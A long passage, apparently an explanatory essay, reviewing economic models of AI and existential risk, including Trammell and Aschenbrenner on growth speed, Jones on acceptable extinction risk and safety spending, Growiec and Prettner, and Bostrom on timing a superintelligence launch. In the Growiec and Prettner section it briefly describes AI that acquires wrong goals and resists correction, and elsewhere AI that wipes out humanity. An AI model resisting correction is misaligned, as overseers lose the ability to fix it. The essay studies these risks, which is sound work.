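| 3.2 percent | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 12% |
| 10 percent | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 20% |

Moderate acceleration helps here, but growth of 10 percent is more dangerous than growth of 2 percent. The usual threshold for "explosive" growth is 30 percent, which would be the safest speed only if the state hazard were 90 times as high or the step risk one-ninetieth as high. So a person can accept that some acceleration would make the world safer and still think a takeoff would be far too fast.

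Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good planner makes faster progress safer by responding to it with more safety spending. Once this spending starts, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with their simulation's settings. Before then, the limit is still 1. In the simulation, the spending doesn't start until around 2049, so the stricter limit would apply today.

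They also warn that their formula understates what society must spend to make simultaneous experiments safe. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against many biological experiments at once, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They do not consider this part of their paper a thorough study of step risk.

The December 2025 version gives the safest speed more prominence. In the abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers total risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an issue of a business newsletter, quotes a passage on what happens above that rate. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, more speed can add risk beyond some limit, but the safest rate stays above zero as long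 as there is any state risk.

According to the 2024 abstract, acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration directly adds to risk. The new abstract is easier to apply to a takeoff because it allows that growth can be too fast. A safest growth rate above zero is an argument against permanent stagnation, but nobody knows whether the world is now growing faster or slower than that.

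### When safety keeps to the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration makes survival impossible. Suppose the hazard is

δ = A/(1 + t)²,

where t is time. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while something else makes it safer every year regardless of what technology does. This could be the slow improvement of laws, treaties and trust between governments. Let technology grow as A = (1 + t)^k, so a larger k means faster progress.

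| Speed of progress | Cumulative hazard | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (stagnation) | 1 | 37% |
| k = 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| k = 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| k = 1.5 | infinite | 0 |

Here stagnation is the safest option, because the world keeps getting safer while technology stands still. When k is 1 or more, technology offsets so much of the yearly improvement that the hazard falls too slowly for its sum to be finite, and catastrophe becomes certain.

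The example uses the same mathematics as the rest of the paper, except that acceleration speeds up only one of the two things that determine the hazard. The main theorem holds only if every influence on the hazard speeds up together or a planner adjusts safety policy as technology advances. The argument for speed is therefore weakest where safety depends on elections, court cases or long-running tests, which are hard to speed up by increasing output.

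### Doubts about the planner

The "time of perils" idea, made famous by Carl Sagan, is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which risk will fall to a low level for good. Thorstad, who also criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion, doubts that anyone has shown this to be true, and asks why the hazard rate should decline if technology causes the danger and is advancing rapidly.

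Thorstad considers the existential risk Kuznets curve probably the best available answer, but his paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* raised several objections to the earlier model. In that model, the danger came from how much people consumed. This makes sense for climate change, since burning more fuel does more damage, but people who worry about AI and engineered pathogens think the danger comes from the technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model avoids this problem, and it largely does, because its hazard depends directly on technology.

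Thorstad also pointed out that safety technology can be dangerous. A system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. In the 2024 model, society can always lower the hazard by spending more, so such side effects never cancel the benefit. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for every future technology.

His objection to the planner is harder to answer. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country prefers to let others pay for it, and politicians rarely look beyond the next election. The model can account for impatience, because the planner may discount the future at any rate, but with only one planner it cannot account for rivalry. A single world government would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, but two hostile governments may each build them no matter how rich they become.

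Actual spending is also low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about 100 million dollars in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They consider this figure far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. They concede that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration. But they think slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the advantages of growth.

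Ben Snodin criticized the earlier model for leaving out much of the world. Its results depended on a single formula for the hazard, with fixed exponents. He argued that the risk will in practice depend on which technologies people develop, the order in which they develop them, and how stable their institutions are. He thought the model was only weak evidence for its more detailed conclusions. But he accepted that richer people would be willing to spend more on their survival, and that a time of perils can follow from fairly simple assumptions.

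The 2024 paper includes a more general proof that doesn't rely on a particular formula. This answers part of Snodin's criticism, but not his point about the order of inventions. In the main theorem, acceleration still means moving faster along one fixed path, with every invention arriving in the same order.

### Speeding up defences instead of everything

Differential technological development aims to change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up those that make the world safer and slowing down those that make it more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this can work better than changing the speed of everything. For example, supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of a pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

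In a hypothetical case, a tool for making pathogens arrives in year 10, a vaccine against them arrives in year 20, and the hazard is 1 percent a year while the tool exists without the vaccine.

| Change | Tool arrives | Vaccine arrives | Years exposed | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Both arrive in half the time | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 0.05 |
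| Only the tool arrives in half the time | Year 5 | Year 20 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Vaccine five years earlier | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Vaccine five years earlier, tool five years later | Year 15 | Year 15 | 0 | 0 |

Speeding up both technologies halves the risk, as the theorem predicts. Bringing only the vaccine forward by five years also halves the risk. If researchers also delay the dangerous tool by five years, the exposure disappears.

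*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* argues that even a few years of such reordering could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. It adds that this doesn't require slowing science, since scientists could direct their effort towards goals other than acceleration. The commenter who worried about a high peak similarly suggested raising the share of resources that goes to safety while keeping growth the same.

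It is hard to know which technologies to favour. Research that helps a vaccine designer predict how a virus will mutate may also help someone design a worse virus. A government could restrict the most dangerous experiments more easily than it could sort all of biology into safe and dangerous parts. A country might also hesitate to delay a weapon its rivals are still developing.

### Whether an AI takeoff is balanced

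Some readers have applied the theorem to AI. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* (Faster, please!) describes the 2024 paper and ends by suggesting that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger. This is true of state risk, but not of step risk that careful preparation would reduce.

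An AI takeoff would speed up software much more than factories, and it might hardly speed up laws and treaties at all. This is closer to the example in which safety advances at its usual pace than to the theorem's balanced acceleration.

AI safety research might also fall behind research on making AI more capable. The commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cited two arguments for this. Wei Dai argued that safe general AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth leaves more time to solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. If he is right, a takeoff that supplies millions of automated researchers and more chips would widen the gap. But both arguments predate AI systems that do research. If these systems turn out to be as good at finding flaws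 in AI as at improving it, developers could assign enough of them to safety research for it to keep up.

The danger from superintelligence may also be mostly step risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that developing superintelligence is a single trial that humanity either survives or doesn't, unlike a danger that returns every year. A benign superintelligence might then remove the other existential risks. On that view, faster progress would bring the trial sooner without making it safer.

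If a takeoff fits the next hundred years of progress into ten, and policy adjusts as promptly as the model assumes, the cumulative hazard falls by about 0.13 and the probability of survival rises from 65 to about 74 percent, according to a rough calculation with the simulation's settings. This gain would disappear if the takeoff itself added a 12 percent chance of catastrophe that slower progress would have avoided.

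That comparison favours speed more than it should, because it assumes that governments add ten years' worth of safety every year. A planner can choose a new value of x instantly, but a government has to pass a budget, then hire and train inspectors. If it fell behind, the world would have the technology of a later decade with the safety measures of an earlier one, and the hazard would be higher than at any point on the planner's curve.

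## How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which speed gives humanity the best chance of surviving. But people also want growth because it makes them richer, and they might accept some danger to get it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Jones works out how much danger would be worth accepting if AI raised growth but could also kill everyone. He calls his figures for the danger "completely made up", since his aim was to show what the answer depends on.

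### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g while it runs, with a chance δ each year of killing everyone. Society chooses in advance the number of years, T, to run it. To keep the model simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and consumption per person is then c = c₀e^(gT) every year forever, where c₀ is today's level.

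One more year of running the AI brings a chance δ of losing lives that are worth u(c) a year. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the loss equals the gain, which happens when

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from the usual American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this value rises as people get richer.

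Suppose the AI brings 10 percent yearly growth and a 1 percent yearly hazard. Then g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. In the logarithmic case, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, v equals 6 + ln(c/c₀). It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The cumulative hazard is then 0.4, so the probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. Society would be right to take that risk for a 67 percent chance of becoming 55 times richer.

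If the hazard is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on.

### When more consumption adds little

The logarithmic case is the one where γ from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, also called risk aversion by economists, equals 1. If γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of a further dollar to a quarter of what it was, and v equals 7c/c₀ − 1. v then reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57 percent. The table gives Jones's results for 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard.

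| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The answer changes so much because well-being has an upper limit when γ is above 1. On a scale where death counts as 0 and γ is 2, an average American life today scores 6, and no amount of consumption can raise the score above 7. Someone who already has six-sevenths of the possible well-being has little reason to risk death for the last seventh.

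Poorer people have more to gain from faster growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. This person would run the AI for more than five years at the 2 percent hazard that the average American refuses, accepting a risk of about 10 percent. Someone who consumes ten times the average values a year of life at 69 years of consumption and would refuse almost any such AI. Countries with different incomes could therefore disagree about whether to use AI even if they agreed about its dangers.

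The estimates that put γ above 1 therefore favour caution. But they come from how people save and work at ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how much people enjoy consuming 55 times as much. The ceiling on wellbeing comes from the formula economists fit to this behaviour, and it might be higher than the formula implies if AI created goods that people valued far more than today's.

### What infinite consumption is worth

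Jones also considers a singularity in which consumption becomes infinite immediately. In this model, all the risk comes at the launch, and society either launches the AI or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year.

When γ is 2, infinite consumption gives everyone a score of 7. Ordinary growth would also raise the score from 6 towards 7, but more slowly. Jones discounts future well-being at an effective 2 percent a year, which makes the weighted average without AI 6.5. The gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of survival times 7 is more than 6.5, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6.5/7, or about 7 percent. Even an AI that brought 10 percent growth would justify a risk of up to 4.9 percent.

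If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is one reason to doubt that the logarithmic case (γ = 1) describes what people want.

### When AI also lengthens lives

An AI that speeds up all research would probably also find cures. Jones therefore assumes it would halve ordinary mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction at launch, with 1.01 standing for the logarithmic case.

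| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If faster growth also lengthens lives, even cautious people accept an extinction risk of more than 1 in 4. Apart from discounting, a second century of good life can be worth nearly as much as the first, whereas a second car is worth less than the first. Jones says longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how long people can expect to live. He told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that the size of this effect was surprising.

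Nearly all of the increase comes from medicine. With γ at 2, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 26 percent for an AI that halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent. The case for a dangerous AI therefore depends on whether safer research could produce the same cures. If it could, at nearly the same time, the acceptable risk would fall back towards 5 percent. Bostrom's main reason for haste is longer lifespans.

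These thresholds are close to researchers' estimates of the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A planner with γ = 2 would refuse a 10 percent risk if AI only made people richer, but would accept it if AI also doubled their lifespans.

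### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. According to Gilson (2026), Jones has two dangers in mind: a weapon such as an AI-designed virus falling into the wrong hands, and an AI that itself wipes out humanity.

He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the $85,000 the country produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 percent of output a year, not counting the value of future generations.

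How much society should spend on AI safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction at the end of a decade, and research could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output on research would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. When Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions, the optimal share averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was very low or hard to reduce, and at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them.

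These figures, from a March 2025 draft, look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending a year's output costs 85,000 dollars per person and reduces risk by 0.25 percentage points, a reduction worth 25,000 dollars per person. The model appears to include the full safety benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. If so, the main example justifies no spending unless society also values future generations or the first projects are much more effective than Jones assumes. The published chapter's abstract keeps the claim that spending at least 1 percent of output a year is justified in most scenarios.

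A simpler test avoids the problem. Spending 1 percent of output every year for ten years costs about 8,500 dollars a person. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.915 percent. For the United States, 1 percent of output is about 270 billion dollars a year. By comparison, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that the world spent around 50 million dollars in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Spending has probably grown since then, but it is still so low that the most useful projects may lack money. Those projects could easily pass this test, even if the trillionth dollar spent would not.

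### When people would rather not build it

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion about whether to build AI at all. They study transformative AI, defined as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, AI that takes over decision-making raises annual growth from 1.75 percent to as much as 40 percent. But this AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or acquire them later and resist correction.

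With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction, while one with risk aversion of 2 would accept a risk of only about 1 in 90,000. The second planner would refuse to build the AI if it were certain to cause extinction within 379 years, or if it brought a 30 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 30 percent chance of extinction some centuries later. If the hazard kept rising as people got richer, this planner would never build the AI.

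Jones's planner has the same risk aversion but accepts an extinction risk of about 5 to 7 percent. The difference comes mostly from how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set well-being to zero at the subsistence level, and their results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level, as would happen if they measured consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year. With risk aversion of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or roughly two billion dollars, while Jones values it at six years of consumption. Under Growiec and Prettner's values, well-being is already so close to its upper limit that further gains in consumption could justify almost no risk.

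Using Jones's value of life while keeping the same growth and discount rates raises the acceptable risk from 1 in 90,000 to about 8 percent. The planner would then refuse faster growth if it meant certain extinction within about 85 years, rather than within 379 years. People with ordinary attitudes to risk would still reject many of the dangers that AI experts consider possible, but they would not require AI to be almost perfectly safe.

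The valuation matters less in the logarithmic case, where it makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption. Even there, Growiec and Prettner find that people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds in an economy growing by 30 percent a year, because consumption would return to its starting level after about seven years. But the first years would be terrible, and no government could collect a tax that large.

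### Stopping, waiting and learning

In Jones's first model, all danger ends when society switches the AI off. If some danger remains, stopping achieves less, which justifies running the AI for longer. If a quarter of the 1 percent hazard remains after the shutdown, perhaps because criminals have copies, another year of running adds only 0.75 percentage points of risk. A planner with γ at 2 would then run the AI for 7.2 years instead of 4.5. The objection that stagnation is itself risky also supports a longer run if AI would reduce the other dangers. A danger that AI doesn't change makes no difference, because people face it equally whether they stop or continue.

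The first model also assumes that growth ends with the shutdown, which makes stopping look worse than it is. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a 2024 EA Forum post by Tom Houlden that extends Jones's paper, lets consumption keep growing by 2 percent a year without AI. In the nearly logarithmic case, if AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, this change cuts the best time to run it from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, such an AI is no longer worth running. The 2 percent growth without AI matters much less if AI brings 30 percent growth.

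Waiting could also make the AI safer, which Jones mentions as a reason to delay but leaves out of the analysis. Houlden tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause helps only if further consumption remains valuable and either the planner discounts the future little or the hazard falls to 0.9 percent. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. When it doesn't help, it lowers that value by up to about 0.4 percent. Cautious planners gain less from a pause because they would run the AI only briefly anyway. Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in his code that had hidden some worthwhile pauses.

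Nobody knows the hazard, and a small error in estimating it can be fatal. In the logarithmic case, a planner who believes it is 1 percent runs the AI for 40 years. If it is really 2 percent, the chance of extinction over that time is 55 percent. A planner who considers the two values equally likely should run the AI for about seven and a half years. Uncertainty therefore makes a planner who was sure of 1 percent much more cautious, and one who was sure of 2 percent slightly less so. If tests could reveal the true hazard, waiting for the results would often be best, because society can launch an AI later but cannot undo an extinction.

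The dangers of AI may arrive before most of the growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that tasks AI cannot do will hold back growth for some time, while a single weak point may be enough for a disaster. An AI that is superhuman only at programming could help someone hack a virology laboratory long before it doubled incomes. In the early years, g/δ could therefore be far below its later value, which favours waiting until AI can deliver more of the benefits.

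### Whose lives count, and who decides

In Jones's first model, the weight given to future generations doesn't affect the acceptable extinction risk, because they share equally in the gains and the losses. In the singularity model, caring more about them usually makes society accept less risk. If the effective discount rate falls from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does. Ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway, so the singularity puts the entire future at risk for a temporary advantage.

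Longer lives reverse this result. If mortality is halved, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent at the same low discount rate. This is partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a planner who counts everyone equally would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. But both figures assume that society must launch the AI now or give up the longer lives forever. Someone who hardly discounts the future would wait a century for a safer AI if it could still bring the longer lives.

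Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Either way, each person has a 10 percent chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or have children, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

The models' least realistic assumption is that a single planner decides, and without one the risk taken is probably higher than they recommend. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of AI companies are less risk-averse than most people, given their past success in business. They report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of doom at about 10 to 25 percent in interviews while continuing to develop AI. A planner with logarithmic utility could accept such a risk in exchange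 for 10 percent growth, but a planner with γ = 2 could accept it only if people also lived longer. In Jones's model, wealth should make these men more careful, so either they are unusually willing to take risks or something else is pushing them to continue.

Competition is one such pressure. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, argues that the first company to develop transformative AI would win most of the market and could lock its own preferences into the AI's goals. Companies may therefore keep racing even if they expect the result to be dangerous. Each company's owners would receive much of the profit from success, while everyone else would bear nearly all of the loss from extinction. Jones suggests studying a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. The tax would make companies pay for some of the danger they create, although they might avoid it by moving their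 data centres abroad.

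## When to launch superintelligence if waiting also costs lives

In Jones's model, longer lives justified far more risk than extra consumption did. Bostrom starts from the prospect of longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and asks when people now alive should want someone to launch a superintelligence that might kill them all or cure ageing. He leaves out everyone not yet born, and most of the paper's critics object to that.

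Bostrom's comparison of the launch to heart surgery also applies to timing. When to operate depends partly on how fast the patient is declining and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Here, the disease is ordinary mortality, and safety research makes the surgeon more skilful.

### The 97 percent threshold

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At a constant death rate, the average remaining life is one divided by the rate, so people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

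Suppose a launch today kills everyone with probability x. Life expectancy is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.971.

Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of death is below 97 percent. At a risk of 96 percent, life expectancy would be 56 years, although everyone would very probably die that day. The average is high only because people would live so long if they survived.

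The general formula allows for differences in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching at once is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
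|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because ageing proves hard to stop. The acceptable risk then falls to one in three, unless life also gets much better. So the 97 percent figure depends almost entirely on assuming that a successful launch would end ageing for people now alive.

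### How long to wait for safer AI

The first model offers only two choices, now or never. If safety research keeps reducing the danger, a later launch may be better. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it, so that the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). Life expectancy with a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies three things: the chance of still being alive at the launch, the chance that it succeeds, and the life expectancy afterwards. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to

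p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already lower than p*, the best time is now.

If the risk of failure is 20 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, another year of research raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of one-fortieth. But the model assumes that one person in 40 dies during that year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a year of research raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of one-tenth, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.

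The model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which is one divided by the 40 years of life expectancy. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real rate is only about 0.8 percent a year, because most people now alive are decades from death. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short wait.

The table gives delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for several starting risks, with the launch threshold p* worked out from the formula.

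| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | 5% at start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1 percent | 69% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10 percent | 19% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
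| 99 percent | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4, but a commenter who recalculated the results found that its own formula gives 31.4.)

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If research removes 90 percent of the danger every year, the launch is nearly safe within two years, and waiting longer gains little. If research removes only 1 percent a year, people would grow old and die while the danger hardly changed, so in this model it is better to launch now, even at a risk of 50 percent. The longest waits are justified when progress falls between these extremes, or when the starting risk is so high that even slow progress is worth waiting for.

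An early launch in the top rows of the table therefore means that waiting wouldn't help, not that the launch is safe.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about benefits that are far in the future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years of life expectancy after a successful launch are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years expected without a launch are worth about 18. Success then makes a person's remaining life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times. If safety never improved, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 44 percent. If safety improves by 1 percent a year and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years.

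A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, though only up to a point. The next table uses a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3 percent | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after success | 6.7 years |
| The same, with life ten times as good after success | 4.1 years |
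| Life twice as good, with caution about long lifespans | 8.4 years |

By Bostrom's formula, the best delay would still be about 3.6 years even if life after superintelligence were infinitely good. When that life is good enough, people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching it, and a few years of research still improve that chance by more than the deaths and discounting take away.

Impatience can lengthen or shorten the best delay, depending on how much life improves after the launch. If life is no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay in this example from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life soon.

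The last row of the table allows for people who value additional years less when they already expect many. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends immediately. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics under which doubling a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable, so a person would refuse this bet. But a life 35 times as long is still worth about 14 times as much, and without discounting the first threshold falls only from 97 to 93 percent. Researchers based the estimate on choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds for 1,400 years.

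### Who gains from an early launch

People have an average of 40 years left to live, but this varies widely. If everyone would have 1,400 years after a successful launch and the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula for p* implies that someone with five years left should favour an immediate launch at any risk up to about 65 percent. Someone with 60 years left should accept only 13 percent, so if the risk starts at 20 percent, they should wait about four years. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain than comfortable people.

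Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom concludes that this view favours a shorter delay, because the old, the sick and the poor tend to gain from an early launch. He notes that people in poor countries have somewhat fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

The best delay becomes significantly longer if people who die young are the worst off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. A young person then has decades to lose from a failed launch and less to gain from a successful one.

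Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people still value being alive, but weaker evidence about how much anyone would value another century of life after 700 years.

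### Quick to capability, slow to deployment

In the model so far, the risk falls at a steady rate and someone could launch at any time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also has a model with several phases. In the first, nobody has a system capable enough to launch, and safety researchers work with weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but its developers hold it back from full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

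In one scenario the capable system exists from the start. With a risk of 50 percent on the first day, the assumed rates of progress have these effects:

| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Following year | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Next five years | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Afterwards | no limit | 2% | falling slowly |

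The best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the first two stages. Waiting through the five-year third stage would raise the chance of success from 74 to 80 percent, a proportional gain of 8 percent, but about 12 percent of the people alive would die during that stage at the model's death rate. The best pause is under four months if the starting risk is 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent.

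In another scenario, the capable system is five years away, and research on weaker systems reduces the risk by only 5 percent a year until then. With a starting risk of 50 percent, a planner who could bring the system forward would do best to build it immediately and launch it after the same 1.3-year pause, because 1.3 years of work on the capable system reduces the risk more than five years of work on weaker ones. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 80 percent, the planner would have no reason to hurry, because every source of safety would then be worth waiting for.

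The advice depends heavily on the assumed rates, which Bostrom chose to illustrate a plausible pattern rather than estimated from data. It also rests on the assumption that a capable system does no harm while its developers study it. But he also considers a more dangerous pause, in which nearly finished AI enables weapons or political turmoil that double the ordinary death rate. With a starting risk of 80 percent, this shortens the best pause from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

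A medical breakthrough before the launch would instead favor a longer pause. If it cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause in the same case would be 18 years. A commenter complained that the paper treats this as a side case, though better medicine is the obvious alternative for people who don't want to die. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to justify a later launch, but added that technical progress has been slow.

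### Letting tests decide

Fixing the launch date in advance makes sense only if developers know the risk. In another version of the model, they consider seven possible risk levels, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely, and they run a test each time research has removed another fifth of the danger. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 20 percent of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system because it fails repeatedly, but they hardly help developers distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

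When systems can be tested before launch, the best plan is to let the results determine when to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because systems that keep passing can launch sooner, though the average risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. These gains disappear if a company has already promised a launch date and ignores the results.

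### How pauses go wrong

The models have a single planner who can choose any date. In practice somebody has to impose a pause and somebody has to end it, and Bostrom lists many ways in which this could go badly:

- A pause that comes too early looks pointless, and people are less willing to pause again when it would help.
- Badly designed rules produce paperwork without reducing the danger, or an exemption for national security moves the work into military laboratories.
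- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause. When it ends, developers can make a sudden leap, and people have had no chance to get used to weaker systems.
- Governments build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause, and it outlasts its purpose.
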